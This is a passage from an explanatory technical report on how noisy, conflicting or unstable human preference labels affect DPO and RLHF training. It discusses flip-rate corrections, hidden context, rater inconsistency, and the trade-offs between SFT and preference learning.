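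Below a noise rate of 30%, each ten-point increase in noise lowered the win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. The paper's warning that ten points of noise can lower the win rate by 30 points therefore applies only to data that is already close to random. Training still helped at 45% noise, with win rates above one half, but was harmful at 50%.

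A theoretical result explains why the damage accelerates. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, show that, with a loss corrected for the flips, reaching a given quality takes roughly

$$\frac{1}{(1-2\varepsilon)^2}$$

times as many comparisons as with clean labels. That is 1.6 times as many at a flip rate of 10%, 6 times at 30%, 25 times at 40% and 100 times at 45%. Gao and colleagues kept the amount of data fixed, so higher noise left them with much less usable information.

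The experiments used three kinds of noise. One flipped labels at random, while the other two made mistakes more likely when the answers were close in quality. All three did similar harm at a given noise rate. When errors fell mainly on close pairs, keeping only pairs with a clear difference in quality improved the results, even though a good threshold removed more than half the data. This filtering didn't help with random flips, which are as common among clear pairs as among close ones. Too strict a threshold made the model worse by leaving too little data.

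The filter had an unrealistic advantage, because it used the scores of the same model that defined the correct labels. A developer with such a model could correct the labels instead of filtering. A stronger KL penalty, which a developer could easily apply, did not help and sometimes made the results worse.

Later work still relies heavily on artificially flipped labels. *PLC-DPO* (2026) tests its method by swapping the preferred and rejected answers in up to 30% of pairs, chosen at random. Random swaps are easy to control, but *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* points out that real disagreement is greater on complex or ambiguous prompts. If labellers are right 95% of the time on easy prompts and 45% on hard ones, their average accuracy looks acceptable, but training on the hard prompts favours the wrong answers.

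### Correcting for a known flip rate

Chowdhury and colleagues' method, robust DPO, changes the loss so that random flips cancel out on average. Write L(a, b) for the ordinary DPO loss when the label says that a beat b. For a pair with recorded winner w and loser l, the new loss is

$$\hat L = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,L(w,l) - \varepsilon\,L(l,w)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

Suppose a quarter of labels are flipped and the model gives the better answer in a pair an 80% chance of winning. The DPO loss is 0.22 with a correct label and 1.61 with a flipped one, so it averages 0.57. The robust loss corrects for this without anyone having to identify the flipped labels. It is −0.47 when the label is right and 2.30 when it is wrong, so it averages 0.75 × (−0.47) + 0.25 × 2.30 = 0.22, the same as the DPO loss with clean labels.

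The researchers tested the loss by training GPT-2 Large to write positive film reviews, with 40% of the labels flipped. A separate model scored how positive the reviews were. After 1,000 steps, the average score was 0.88 with ordinary DPO and 0.99 with robust DPO, which matched DPO on clean labels. An older correction that only softens the labels did worse than no correction, at 0.83. Applying the same idea as robust DPO to a separate reward model raised the score after reinforcement learning from 0.78 to 0.94.

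The method requires the developer to know ε. An estimate that is too low leaves some of the noise in place, and one that is too high can be worse. If the true rate is 10% and the developer assumes 25%, the average loss on a pair becomes 1.3 times the clean loss minus 0.3 times the loss for the reversed pair. The model can then lower its loss without limit by becoming more certain, even about close calls.

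Chowdhury and colleagues tried several flip rates and kept the one with the best accuracy on held-out comparisons. This is reasonable for random flips, even if the held-out labels are noisy too, because the more accurate model still scores higher on average. For Anthropic's helpful and harmless data (HH-RLHF), the best setting was 10%, far below the 39% that *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* estimates. The best setting for training isn't necessarily the true error rate, but the gap shows how uncertain the flip rate can be even when a method treats it as known.

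Other corrections try to find suspect pairs. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) lists methods that reduce the influence of uncertain pairs, treat wrong labels as rare outliers, or look for unusual differences in perplexity between the two answers in a pair. All of them still need a way to tell a mistake from an uncommon preference.

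### When both sides are right

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a labeller's choice but isn't given to the reward model, such as who the labeller is, which instructions they followed or what mood they were in. Its example is a chatbot that advises students on applying to university. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American grant for low-income students, so training makes the chatbot mention it less.

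Suppose answer G mentions the grant and answer N leaves it out, and N is worth 1 point more to 80% of users. To the other 20%, G is worth 10 points more, because they can't afford to study without the grant. On average, G is better by 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 points per user. But a comparison records only which answer won, so N wins 80% of the time and the reward model learns to score it 1.39 points higher. With a KL penalty as weak as InstructGPT's, the best policy under this reward would almost never mention the grant.

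No labeller in this example made a mistake, but the data look exactly as they would if everyone preferred N and a fifth of the labels had been flipped. Robust DPO with ε set to 0.2 would therefore treat the low-income users' choices as errors and train the model as if everyone preferred N. A correction that works well for random noise can thus remove the little influence a minority had.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data on randomly chosen pairs, the learned reward ranks answers by a voting rule called Borda count. An answer's Borda count is its average chance of beating the alternatives, so the result depends on which alternatives labellers see. Suppose the comparisons also include four clumsy answers that mention the grant. Well-off users rank them below both G and N, while low-income users rank them below G but above N. N still wins 80% of its comparisons. G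 beats N only 20% of the time but beats the clumsy answers every time, for an average of 84%, so the reward now puts G first even though nobody's preferences have changed. In InstructGPT, SFT models wrote most of the compared answers, so SFT could affect how the preference stage settles a disagreement.

The researchers address this by training a model to predict a range of scores for each answer. A wide range is a sign that people may disagree for reasons the model has no information about. When trained on HH-RLHF, the model detected the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness. Penalising answers with a wide range also made it less likely to favour answers to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safety training.

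Real labellers disagree about the kinds of things this theory would suggest. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) examined samples from two preference datasets and found disputes over length, layout, personal taste and whether to refuse. Labellers also often disagreed about which of two refusals was better. A developer may be happy to let the majority decide how long answers should be, but a split over refusals needs a policy decision, because the majority may not be applying the developer's rule.

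Recording who the labellers are may not reveal much of the hidden context. In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 people rate how harmful 150 prompts were, from 0 to 100. They chose mostly borderline prompts to study disagreement. Features of the prompts explained about 27% of the variation in ratings. The raters' demographic and psychological traits explained 2.3%, or 6.9% when the researchers allowed traits to interact.

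### Labellers who may have no settled view

Some labellers might have no stable preference. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that people often answer questions they have no opinion on, or form an opinion on the spot from whatever the wording brings to mind. One person in their data scored the same exchange, "Hello" followed by a standard greeting, at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.

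The paper's evidence for how common this is comes from PRISM, a dataset of people's scores for chatbot answers, and from PluriHarms. In PRISM, 136 of 683 near-identical pairs scored by the same person differed by at least 15 points out of 100. An appendix reports 24,138 of 43,933 pairs at the same similarity threshold, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. In PluriHarms, raters' scores differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases where two prompts made the same request in different words. But that test used only three pairs of prompts, and a single researcher judged them equivalent.

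The paper's best-known claim is that removing highly inconsistent raters changes the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues measured inconsistency by grouping the prompts into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and comparing the variance of each person's ratings within a theme with the variance of that person's ratings across random sets of prompts. They didn't compare repeated ratings, since nobody in PluriHarms rated the same prompt twice. On this measure, a rater who carefully distinguishes mild from serious requests within a theme can look less consistent than one who calls everything about self-harm equally dangerous.

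The researchers repeatedly drew panels of five raters and compared their majority verdicts with those of panels drawn from all raters. The verdict differed on 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3%) when the panels came from the more consistent half, and on 11 when they came from the less consistent half. The researchers don't show how they calculated their headline figure of 18.6%, but the two counts add up to 28, or 18.7% of the prompts, so the figure may combine them. If it does, it doesn't measure the effect of removing inconsistent raters alone.

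Even 11.3% is hard to interpret without comparing it with the result for random halves of the raters. Small panels can easily reach different verdicts on borderline prompts, and PluriHarms contains many such prompts. The reported 13-point shift in average ratings is the gap between the two halves. With halves of equal size, dropping one would move the overall average by about half as much.

The less consistent raters gave lower harm ratings, with a correlation of −0.65 between inconsistency and average harm rating, which suggests that their inconsistency is more than random noise. Filtering them out would therefore raise the average harm rating as well as make the data more uniform. It is unclear whether filtering would also make the data more accurate, and Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has shown that it improves a reward model.

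Their practical advice is better supported than their headline claim. They suggest that each labeller judge 5–8% of items twice, with at least 20 other items in between. Repeating 5% of a 10,000-label job at 50 cents per label would add $250. A changed answer shows that the label was unstable, while a minority answer given twice probably reflects a real view or a consistent reading of the instructions. Many existing datasets don't allow this check. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) notes that timestamps are often available but rater identities may not be. It also notes that averaging recovers people's preferences only if every label reflects the same stable target.

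### Which stage tolerates disagreement better

The answer depends on why labellers disagree. Consider three cases, assuming that both stages learn perfectly, that users get unmodified samples from the model, and that the KL penalty is as weak as InstructGPT's:

| Labels | After SFT | After the preference stage |
|---|---|---|
| 30% are random mistakes | 30% of answers are wrong | Almost none are wrong |
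| 60% share a misconception | 60% are wrong | Almost all are wrong |
| 20% favour mentioning the grant | 20% mention it | Almost none mention it |

SFT reproduces the mixture, while the preference stage turns a modest majority into a near certainty. This is helpful when the majority is right and the rest are mistaken. When the majority shares an error or a minority has a real need, SFT keeps more of the better answers, though it gives them to users at random. (Sampling an SFT model at a low temperature has much the same effect as the preference stage.)

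No experiment has compared the two stages by putting the same labellers' errors into each. The nearest results suggest that the preference stage tolerates random errors better. Gao and colleagues' models still improved with 45% of preference labels wrong, whereas ordinary SFT on short answers, 30% of them wrong, left Llama 3.1 8B worse at MMLU than before training. But the first test measured wins over a model's earlier answers, and the second measured accuracy on multiple-choice questions. SFT on long reasoning traces also tolerated far more errors than SFT on these short answers.

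Geng and colleagues came closer by using the same weak answers in both ways, and found that they did harm only as demonstrations. *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024) is consistent with this, finding that DPO is resilient to noise in individual answers but vulnerable to flipped labels. The preference stage can therefore work with labellers who write badly, as long as they can still tell which answer is better. Meta's Llama 2 team believed that people differ less when comparing answers than when writing them, but the agreement rates above cover only comparisons, so they can't confirm this.
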